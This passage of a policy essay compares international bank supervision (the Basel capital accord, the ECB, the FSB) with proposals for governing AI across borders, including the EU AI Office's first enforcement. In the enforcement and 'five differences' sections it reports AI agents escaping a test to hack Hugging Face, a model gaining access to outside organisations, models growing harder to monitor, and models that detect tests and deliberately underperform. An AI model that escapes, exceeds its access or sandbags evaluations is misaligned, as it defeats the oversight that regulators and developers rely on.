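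On 14 January, X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The blocks may have contributed, but X also faced investigations elsewhere. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened one on 12 January, California's attorney general announced another on the 14th, and the European Commission followed on the 26th. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, a far greater threat to X than losing Malaysian users for 12 days.

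Indonesia's speed in this case supports host control. It acted four days before California, xAI's home state, announced its investigation, and did not need to test the model or read its documentation. The safeguards were less impressive, because journalists who tested Grok in early February could still get it to make sexualised pictures of people who had not consented.

### Downloadable models and missing experts

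Host authorities have much less power over a model that people can download. An authority can still fine a local employer for using a biased hiring tool, whether the model runs abroad or on the employer's own computers. It can also order a local cloud company to remove a copy. But it cannot find every copy on a private computer, and people likely to misuse a model are especially unlikely to register it.

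A shortage of experts also limits hosts. Indonesian officials could recognise an abusive picture, but few governments could tell whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen. Heijmans and colleagues want European countries to help developing ones build skills in governing and auditing AI, and name Indonesia, South Africa, India and Brazil among possible partners. Until such help arrives, most hosts will have to judge a model's most dangerous abilities from the developer's documents or another country's tests.

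### Market access as leverage

Supporters reply that a host country does not need to control the model if the developer wants customers there. The banks complained about the American rule, but most of those it covered formed holding companies to stay in the American market. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority in March 2023, and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to object to training on their data. South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices.

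This leverage is greatest for the United States, the EU and China, whose markets few global companies would willingly give up. India has some because it has so many users. Italy has more than its size suggests, because other EU regulators enforce the same data protection law and could follow its example. A country of five million people that acts alone has little, and a developer might leave rather than build a special version for it.

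A company may withhold a service even from a rich market rather than accept its rules. In 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. The following year it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Governments may also face pressure from the developer's home country. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

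A host country's leverage also depends on how much it needs the product. The Philippines could do without Grok's picture editor for a week with almost no disruption. A government whose hospitals and tax offices depended on a foreign model would find it much harder to carry out a threat to cut off access, unless it had arranged a substitute beforehand.

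## The case for common standards agreed among national regulators

Governments seldom let foreigners overrule them on how to supervise their own companies. Supporters of common standards therefore propose that officials who do the same job in different countries agree on a rule, which each then enforces at home with powers they already have or can get from their own legislature. This requires no treaty, and a government can still refuse a rule it dislikes.

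A shared rule also removes one excuse for weak rules. A country that makes its banks hold more capital raises their costs, and banks from laxer countries can then undercut them. AI developers can likewise complain that safety tests put them at a disadvantage, but that complaint is much weaker if their rivals' governments adopt the same tests.

It helps if the people who negotiate a rule will also have to apply it. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) examines the officials who attended the Basel Committee between 1975 and 1987. They were senior supervisors and foreign exchange specialists with authority at home, and in Basel they served as expert advisers to the central bank governors. The governors pressed them hard over capital but could not write the reports without them. Some delegates attended more than 50 meetings,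 which gave them time to learn how their counterparts worked.

### How a standard without legal force comes to bind

Once a government writes a Basel standard into its own rules, a bank that falls short is breaking domestic law, and its national supervisor can stop it from paying dividends or, in the end, close it.

Governments have several reasons to adopt a common standard. A host authority can ask whether a foreign bank meets the standard before giving it a licence. Lenders can compare banks' capital ratios and charge weaker banks more. Peer review adds some pressure too. These pressures work best on countries whose banks want to expand abroad.

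### The capital accord of 1988

The best-known Basel standard began with American worries about competition. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) traces it to 1983, when Congress was debating a larger American contribution to the International Monetary Fund during the Latin American debt crisis. Congress asked for a review of capital requirements at large American banks. It also wanted other countries to adopt similar requirements, because it feared foreign banks would otherwise gain an advantage. Japanese banks typically had much less capital than American ones and controlled about an eighth of American banking assets.

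In 1984, Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed an international minimum for bank capital of 5% of total assets. The other central bank governors rejected it. The Basel Committee kept working on bank capital, but its members did not agree on what counted as capital, so it compared large banks under several definitions.

The United States and Britain then bypassed the Committee and, in January 1987, announced their own agreement on a common definition of capital and a method of weighting assets by risk. An ambitious international bank could hardly avoid New York and London, and a Japanese bank that wanted to grow in either city needed the goodwill of its supervisors. Japan joined the agreement later that year. The other members of the Committee now had to either negotiate quickly or accept a rule that three countries had written. The Committee agreed on a common framework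 in December 1987, and the governors adopted it in 1988.

The accord required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. This is how the calculation works for an imaginary bank:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of its own government | $30 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to banks in other rich countries | $25 billion | 20% | $5 billion |
| Home mortgages | $40 billion | 50% | $20 billion |
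| Loans to companies | $75 billion | 100% | $75 billion |
| Total | $170 billion | | $100 billion |

The bank needs $8 billion of capital. At least half of that must be core capital, meaning money shareholders have paid in and reserves the bank has disclosed. Volcker's rule of 5% of total assets would have required almost the same amount, $8.5 billion. But if the bank sold its loans and bought only its own government's bonds, the accord would require no capital, while Volcker's rule would still require $8.5 billion.

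The other half of the capital could take forms that particular countries wanted to count. The British regarded subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other creditors, as comparable to shareholders' money. Switzerland had let banks count hidden reserves since 1961. Japanese banks could include 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings, which helped them until the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.

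The 8% figure was also a compromise. Earlier suggestions were 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987, and most banks already had between 7% and 10%. So the minimum reflected what banks could manage at least as much as what they would need in a crisis. This probably made agreement easier, but it is a weakness in a safety standard.

Governments put the accord into effect in different ways. In 1989 the European Economic Community wrote most of it into two directives, which member states then had to adopt into national law. American banking agencies issued their own rules the same year. Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach the full 8%.

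The accord shows that national regulators can agree on a demanding rule and apply it without a treaty. But Volcker's colleagues turned down the first proposal, and the breakthrough came when two countries with the most important markets acted together. The final deadline came more than eight years after the first proposal, while frontier developers replace their best models several times a year. A mistake in a shared rule would also spread to every country that adopted it.

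### Proposals to copy the financial bodies

In 2019, Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed the first detailed plan for an AI counterpart, a Digital Stability Board. Fay and Medhora developed the idea for the G20 in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021), using the FSB as their model. They pointed out that the FSB had delivered large reforms against powerful opposition without a treaty behind it.

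Fay and Medhora's proposed board would cover AI, large collections of data and online platforms. It would coordinate standards, monitor how countries applied them, look for new risks, try out new kinds of regulation and share what it learned with other organisations. Countries could vary the rules to suit their own values. The platforms would also undergo peer review and would have to open their data and algorithms to the board's risk assessments. Fay and Medhora expected the platforms to resist this, but argued that regulators already had similar access in finance.

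The Financial Stability Board could rely on members whose supervisors already had the legal power to demand a bank's records. In 2021, few governments had such powers over AI developers, so a similar board for AI, which the G20 never created, would have had little to coordinate.

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) also drew on finance. Ian Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman then led the AI developer Inflection AI. They wanted institutions that would identify threats to global stability without stifling innovation, much as the FSB and the International Monetary Fund try to do for the financial system. One would be a scientific panel, and another would try to prevent an AI arms race. The third, according to GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late*, would be a Geotechnology Stability Board to manage AI's disruptive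 effects. Technology companies would have seats alongside governments, unlike banks, which have no seats on the Basel Committee.

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) justified this model on the grounds that financial cooperation operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises its importance. This overstates how separate finance is from politics, since Russia's central bank has lost its access to Basel meetings. The claim fits AI even less well, as Bremmer and Suleyman themselves wrote that Washington and Beijing both see AI as a zero-sum contest. The United Nations voted in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI, which resembles the first institution they proposed, but there is still no stability board.

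The most authoritative appeal came from Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chairman of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain. In January 2024, he urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, Verdict reported. Crónica Económica quoted him as saying cooperation on financial stability was very strong despite geopolitical tensions. He also argued that markets would have reacted much more severely to recent trouble at banks if countries had not adopted Basel III, the tougher standards that followed the 2008 crisis.

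Some of Verdict's interviewees were sceptical. Luke Budka, an AI director at a marketing company, said that hundreds of thousands of models were already running on personal computers, and that countries had shown they could not agree on whether to encourage AI or restrict it. The first point is a serious objection to any rule that works through developers. The second also has some merit, although bank supervisors disagreed about capital for years before 1987. Hernández de Cos, who now heads the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, discussed the challenges of AI for central banks in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026), but governments have not set up an equivalent committee for AI.

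### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to give common standards more force. It would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would apply the standards to their own developers, and the organisation would check whether they were doing so. The proposal combines features of the UN agencies for aviation and shipping with those of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short.

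Certified countries would put pressure on uncertified ones by banning imports of goods that relied on their AI, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. If South Korea were certified, for example, it would turn away cars whose driving software came from an uncertified country, and might stop selling that country memory chips. If South Korea let the cars in anyway, it could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual difficulty with international enforcement, because states would have to act together to avoid punishing an offender.

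The plan would also let developers deal with their own national regulators, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal their secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

The proposal's main weakness is that it needs the largest markets to take part. If the United States stayed outside, certified countries would have to refuse goods that relied on American AI, and few could afford to lose that trade. Customs officers also cannot stop somebody from downloading a model's weights. Trager and colleagues suggested starting with a small group of countries, which is roughly how the capital accord began, but the 1987 group included the United States.

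They also wanted a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the structure within six months. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park that November. Governments did not adopt certification, but Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed.

### The network of AI institutes

These institutes now have a permanent group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates it this year. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

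The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint tests. In the first, members tested a model on two software platforms and compared their methods (Singapore AISI, *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). In the second, they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

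The third and largest exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. In a part led by Singapore, testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An earlier test of ordinary conversation had produced rates of about 99%, but its tasks and models were different, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

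The members had two other AI models judge the agent's attempts and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the judges were too lenient. If humans passed 400 out of 1,000 attempts and all the first judge's errors were lenient, that judge would pass 630. Two countries could therefore test the same agent and reach opposite conclusions.

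The other part, led by Britain, measured hacking ability. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. A regulator that relied on such scores might clear a dangerous model. Doubling how much text the models could process and write in each attempt made almost no difference, although it might matter for stronger models.

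In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how independent evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. Members still disagree about some basic matters, including how freely evaluators should be able to format their reports. They have also discussed how much to publish, since full details of a test for hacking or biological weapons could help people who want to cause harm.

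The network is at about the stage the Basel Committee had reached in 1984, when its members were still comparing definitions of capital. The 8% minimum would have meant little without that work. But the network has no equivalent of the 8%, such as a score above which a developer must add safeguards. Many of its members also lack the authority that Drach found among bank supervisors. Britain's institute cannot even require developers to show it a model, although the EU's AI Office can fine them.

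### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to move from methods to commitments. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
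- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help those that cannot test frontier models themselves.

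Governments could accept all four of these principles without changing anything. The second would be the easiest to turn into a rule like the capital minimum. Governments could agree on what counts as an incident and how many days a developer has to report it, and each could then write the deadline into its own law.

The G20 is a promising place to try because it created the FSB and, unlike the network, includes China, India and Brazil. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home. This may weaken its bargaining position, because other countries would lose little by waiting. In 1987, by contrast, British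 and American supervisors had a specific rule that they were prepared to apply to banks in their own markets.

### Does cooperation make banks safer?

Agreement among regulators is worth having only if it changes what happens inside firms. Thorsten Beck, Consuelo Silva-Buston and Wolf Wagner examined this in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2023), which Beck (2025) summarises. They collected data on supervisory cooperation among 93 countries from 1995 to 2013. The arrangements ranged from information-sharing agreements to a common supervisor. Pairs of countries were more likely to cooperate when a bank failure in one would do more harm in the other, and less likely when their economies and banking systems differed widely.

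The researchers then compared cooperation with the stability of banks that operated across borders. One measure of stability was the Z-score, which estimates how far a bank is from failure. The usual formula adds the bank's return on assets to its capital as a share of assets, then divides the sum by how much the return varies (its standard deviation). A bank with a 1% return, 9% capital and a standard deviation of 2% has a Z-score of 5, so its return would have to fall by five standard deviations to wipe out its capital. The other measure was how a bank's shares performed when the whole market was under stress.

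More cooperation between supervisors was associated with greater stability, but only among relatively small cross-border banks. The improvement came from safer lending and investments rather than from more capital. This makes sense because a supervisor can read a capital ratio from abroad but needs local knowledge to tell whether a loan is sound. The association was also stronger where supervisors were stricter and had better information. The data cannot fully rule out that countries with safer banks were more willing to cooperate in the first place.

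Beck offers several explanations for why the largest banks showed no gain. These banks are more complex, and they may expect a government rescue, which makes supervision less effective. They also have more places to move their risks. In a later study of banking groups from 47 home countries, the same researchers found that when a home authority cooperated more closely with some hosts, the group's subsidiaries in other countries lent more and became riskier. The effect was smaller where the other country had strict supervision or was part of the cooperation.

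The finding is discouraging for AI because frontier developers resemble the largest banks more than the small ones. They are complex, and a developer that faced strict testing in ten countries could try out a risky product in an eleventh. The finding suggests that a standard adopted by most countries may protect them partly at the expense of the few that don't adopt it.

Cooperation also tends to matter most to the country with the least influence. In 2017, the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there was only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. Beck notes that home supervisors treat such countries as an afterthought, and that small hosts often respond by ring-fencing. Kenya belongs to the AI network but probably provides a tiny share of any American developer's revenue, so American officials would have little commercial reason to put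 its concerns first.

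## The case for a single international supervisor

A single international supervisor could inspect developers and punish them without waiting for each government to act. Its supporters argue that national regulators cooperate only while they want the same thing. When their interests differ, a home authority protects its own companies and a host authority seizes whatever it can reach. Both are doing what their own voters expect, so more meetings and better guidelines will not change much. Under a single supervisor, a country like Kenya might get more attention, because the body that examined American developers would answer to Kenya as well as to the United States.

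In 2011, when investors were losing confidence in Italy, the German regulator pressed HypoVereinsbank, a Munich bank, to limit the cash it sent to its Italian parent, UniCredit. That protected German depositors but left UniCredit with less cash when it needed more.

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June was a similar case in AI. State secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to the Dutch parliament that Europeans had no right of appeal. A shared supervisor might have given the Netherlands a vote. But the US government used its export-control law, which it would probably keep even if it joined such a body.

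### The crisis that gave Europe a common bank supervisor

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the fullest example of one supervisor over many countries' banks. It got the job because, by 2012, several euro-area governments and their banks were weakening each other. Banks held large amounts of their own government's bonds and lost money when investors doubted that the government could repay. The government then had to borrow more to rescue the banks. Ireland had already spent about €64 billion on its banks, and in June 2012 Spain asked the other euro countries for up to €100 billion for its own.

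Spain wanted the euro area's rescue fund to put money straight into its banks, so that the debt would not fall on the Spanish state. Germany and other likely payers were unwilling to take on that risk while only Spanish officials supervised the banks. At a summit that month, the leaders agreed that the fund could invest directly in banks once the euro area had an effective common supervisor. The fund never made such an investment.

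The existing treaty already allowed EU governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks if they all agreed, so the leaders did not need a new one. The governments adopted the regulation to do this in October 2013, and the ECB took over on 4 November 2014.

Shortly before that, the ECB and national officials examined 130 banks using common methods. They concluded that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and that 25 of them had been short of capital by a total of €25 billion at the end of 2013. National supervisors had been responsible for all 130.

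### How the ECB and national supervisors divide the work

The ECB directly supervises a bank that meets any of these tests:

- It has more than €30 billion of assets.
- It has more than €5 billion of assets, and they exceed 20% of its country's GDP.
- It is one of the three largest banks in its country.
- It has more than €5 billion of assets and does more than 20% of its business in other participating countries.
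- It has asked for or received money from the euro area's rescue funds.

A bank with €8 billion of assets therefore qualifies in a country with a GDP of €30 billion, but one of that size in Germany would normally stay with German supervisors. Germany had pressed for a size threshold that would leave out most of its local savings banks. About 110 banking groups qualify, and they hold more than 80% of the euro area's bank assets.

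Each of these groups has a joint supervisory team. An ECB official, usually from a different country than the bank, leads the team, and the other members come from the ECB and the national authorities. The team follows the bank all year and proposes how much capital the bank should hold above the legal minimum. Its proposals go to a Supervisory Board, where every participating country has a seat and a simple majority decides. The ECB's Governing Council then has up to ten working days to object. A bank's home country can argue for leniency at the Board but cannot veto a decision.

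The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, remove its managers or make it raise capital. It also grants and withdraws the licences of all banks in the participating countries, including the roughly 1,900 smaller ones that national authorities supervise from day to day. Consumer protection, deposit insurance and, for now, most checks against money laundering remain national.

In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Haselmann, Singla and Vig found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital than banks under national supervisors for loans to the same company. National supervisors had been easier on larger banks, and the ECB ended that favouritism. This is good evidence for the supporters' main claim. But central supervision also made the banks' own risk estimates less informative and shifted some of the riskiest lending to smaller banks outside the ECB's direct supervision.

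### Why a bank might change its legal form

Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth modeled another way for banks to adapt in *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (2019). The bank in their model can operate abroad through either a branch or a subsidiary.

Suppose a parent bank in country A owns a subsidiary in country B. The parent can let the subsidiary fail, but if the subsidiary does well, its profits help the parent pay its own depositors. Careful supervision in B therefore also protects the deposit insurance fund in A. If close monitoring of the subsidiary costs €10 million and on average saves B's insurance fund €8 million and A's fund €5 million, B's supervisor will decide against it because it counts only the €8 million. A common supervisor would count all €13 million and would monitor the subsidiary closely.

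The bank's shareholders would rather avoid close monitoring. They keep the profits from risky loans, while the insurance funds bear the worst of the losses, and a watchful supervisor may stop such lending. So the bank may turn its subsidiary into a branch. The parent must then cover the branch's losses, which leaves less for the insurance funds to pay. If close monitoring would now save the two funds only €9 million in total, the common supervisor will no longer think it worth the €10 million cost.

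The switch can leave the public worse off. A's fund now insures the depositors in B as well, and a large loss in B could cause the parent to fail, when it might otherwise have let its subsidiary there fail and survived. With other numbers, the bank would do better to turn a branch into a subsidiary. Calzolari and colleagues conclude that a common supervisor lowers the public cost of bank failures as long as banks keep the same structure, but may raise it once banks change their structure in response. In an earlier 2016 version of the paper, they also found that some banks would give up expanding abroad.

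There is little direct evidence that banks have done this to escape the ECB. Nordea, a Nordic bank, turned its Danish, Finnish and Norwegian subsidiaries into branches in 2017, and in 2018 it moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki, which brought it under the ECB's supervision. Nordea wanted the same rules as its European rivals and expected to save about €1 billion, largely in fees to Swedish funds. Its case shows that a bank will change both its legal form and its home country if the rules make it worthwhile. Most of the euro area's large cross-border groups have kept their subsidiaries, even though the ECB has encouraged them to consider branches.

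### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest thing in AI to the ECB. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out that enforcement. A German authority therefore cannot fine OpenAI for breaking those rules.

National authorities oversee most of the products that other companies build on the models, such as the Munich hiring tool. If the German authority cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can check the product too.

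Member states have been slow to set up their part of the system. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their single contact point would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| | ECB | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Direct responsibility | About 110 large banking groups | All general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter rules for the most powerful |
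| Permission to operate | Banks need a licence | Developers do not |
| Access | A permanent team for each group | Documents, and access to the model, on demand |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawing the licence | Ordering a model off the EU market |
| Maximum fine | 10% of annual turnover | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Where the most important firms are based | Participating countries | Mostly the United States |

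The last row shows why the AI Office is only limited evidence about a worldwide supervisor. It has replaced 27 separate regulators within the EU, but it is still a host authority for OpenAI, which is based in the United States.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models count as a systemic risk. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright.

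Some of the AI Office's questions concerned break-ins by AI agents over the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed the two companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

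In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

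This is a fast start compared with Ireland's enforcement of data protection law, but so far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The cases may also last a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

The break-ins also exposed two weaknesses. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. An ECB team that follows a bank all year would be more likely to hear about trouble early. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises also object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build up the capacity to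 check those declarations.

The other weakness is legal, because the Act may not cover models that escape from a test. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the answer. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If the courts read that exemption broadly, a developer could keep its most dangerous work outside the Act by not releasing the model. An international supervisor with the same exemption would have the same gap.

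### Proposals for a worldwide body

The idea of a worldwide body predates these incidents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. The closest to a supervisor was an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance, for example through audits and licences. The other three would build scientific agreement about AI, widen access to it and carry out safety research.

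Ho and colleagues argued that national rules may not protect even the country that makes them, because people can use AI systems across borders and the effects of accidents spread. But they doubted that standards could keep up with the technology and left open how to persuade states to take part.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it was the first meeting of all UN members on the subject, and 170 countries took part. The UN's new scientific panel presented its first assessment there, so governments now have a shared source of evidence and a place to discuss it, but they did not create an inspector.

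Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the UN's safety discussions. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they ask for a formal way to bring the panel's evidence into the negotiations before the next dialogue in May. They also want a common baseline for safety, built from existing standards, and a fund to help poorer countries attend.

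A smaller group of governments went further in September. Finland published their appeal on the 21st with signatories from 20 countries, and the Dutch government released it the next day with 21. The European Commission's president also signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access.
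2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The third request is worded cautiously. It does not mention sanctions, and a body that "enables" verification might leave inspections to national authorities. The second request is closer to the Basel approach.

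The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Neither did South Korea, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which notes that not signing does not necessarily mean opposition. Still, the countries that did not sign include the home countries of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Most of the governments that signed would gain influence over foreign companies, while those with the most power to give up did not sign.

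France joined Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain in a declaration on 9 November, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. But the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves oversight with "competent national authorities". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought even this declaration was too weak.

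### Would governments give up the power?

The euro countries gave up control of their banks as part of a bargain. Countries with weak banks hoped for money, and the countries likely to pay wanted to see how it was used. Governments have no common rescue fund for AI to bargain over. Ho and colleagues suggest a possible substitute, which is to share access to frontier AI among the countries that join. That might attract governments worried by the loss of Anthropic's models in June, but it would offer little to the United States, which already has the developers.

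Europe also had a suitable treaty, a central bank and a court that could settle disputes. The founders of a worldwide supervisor would have to build most of this from scratch and bring in the United States and China, which are rivals in AI.

A worse accident might change some minds, though in banking the first big shock was not enough. After the 2008 crisis, EU governments considered giving the ECB supervisory powers but instead set up the European Banking Authority, mainly to write common rules and coordinate national supervisors. They gave the ECB direct supervision only after a second crisis threatened the euro. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming, but they cost governments far less than the €64 billion that Ireland spent.

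The AI Office is a partial counterexample, since EU governments gave it exclusive powers before any comparable AI disaster. Most of them had no frontier developer of their own, so they were mainly pooling power over American companies. Governments with local developers to protect were more reluctant. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France (home of Mistral), Germany (home of Aleph Alpha) and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead.

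The EU is now trying again for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk, it hopes that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will help. It might do better to start with a few willing countries, as the ECB did. But even inside the EU, only two of the countries that kept their own currencies, Bulgaria and Croatia, chose to join the ECB's system, and both were preparing to adopt the euro.

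## The case against using banking as the model

Critics doubt the banking comparison for two reasons. The first is that AI differs so much from banking that arrangements designed for banks would fail. The second is that cooperation can do harm even when it works as planned, because every regulator that adopts a shared rule repeats any mistake in it.

### Five differences

Most of the countries that founded the Basel Committee had banks in one another's territory. Britain was the home authority for Barclays and a host to Citibank, so a British supervisor who ignored an American colleague's questions could expect the same treatment later. But most frontier AI developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Brazil has none, so its officials have little to offer in return for information. This imbalance weakens home-country supervision and common standards, which both depend on governments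 doing each other favours, and if anything strengthens the case for host-country control. It also makes a worldwide supervisor harder to create, because most of its power would have to come from two governments.

Banks also lend to one another, so a failure in one country can cause losses in another within days. This gave governments a selfish reason to care about foreign supervision. Many of AI's harms stay where people use the system, and a government might welcome an accident that set back a rival. The difference is smaller for the most dangerous models. A pathogen made with a model's help would cross borders, and Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a way around one developer's safeguards may work on other developers' systems. Still, governments have not had an AI disaster as costly as a banking crisis. Until they do, designs other than host control will be at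 a disadvantage, because they require governments to restrain their own companies partly for the benefit of foreigners.

A third difference is that a supervisor can subtract a bank's debts from its assets and compare the result with a legal minimum. Mehta accepts that AI has no equivalent figure to audit. Test scores depend on how hard the testers try, and some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. This affects common standards most, because governments can hardly set a minimum for something they cannot measure. A home authority or a worldwide supervisor would also struggle to prove to outsiders that a model was safe. A host that acts on visible harm, as Indonesia did with Grok, has less need for such a measurement.

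But governments had to bargain over what counted as bank capital, and they could bargain over definitions for AI too. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, adds that even core capital includes deferred tax assets, which suited Japanese banks, and the rights to collect mortgage payments, which suited American ones.

AI's pace of change is a bigger problem for rules that need consensus. When the financial crisis began in 2007, the United States was still moving to the second Basel accord, nearly two decades after the first. Mehta says AI's cycles last weeks to quarters. A worldwide supervisor with its own powers could move faster than a committee, much as the ECB can raise one bank's capital requirement without renegotiating the rules. But every AI regulator has less room for error than a bank supervisor. A central bank can lend freely when banks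 run short of cash, but Mehta notes that nobody has a similar remedy for a misaligned AI system that has already spread.

Finally, governments have little military reason to hide a bank's capital ratio, but a foreign inspector who saw the results of the classified American hacking tests would learn something about American cyber weapons. This is the most serious difference between banking and AI for a worldwide supervisor, which would need inspectors from rival countries. Secrecy also limits common standards, because regulators cannot compare secret tests, and it weakens host control, because a home government may forbid the export of a working copy. Military secrecy favours only home-country supervision, which other countries have reason to distrust because there are so few home countries.

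Despite these differences, the banking record is still relevant, though it is better evidence about how officials behave than about which ratio to use. AI regulators will answer to their own governments whatever they measure, as the German officials did in the HypoVereinsbank case.

### Verdier on networks of regulators

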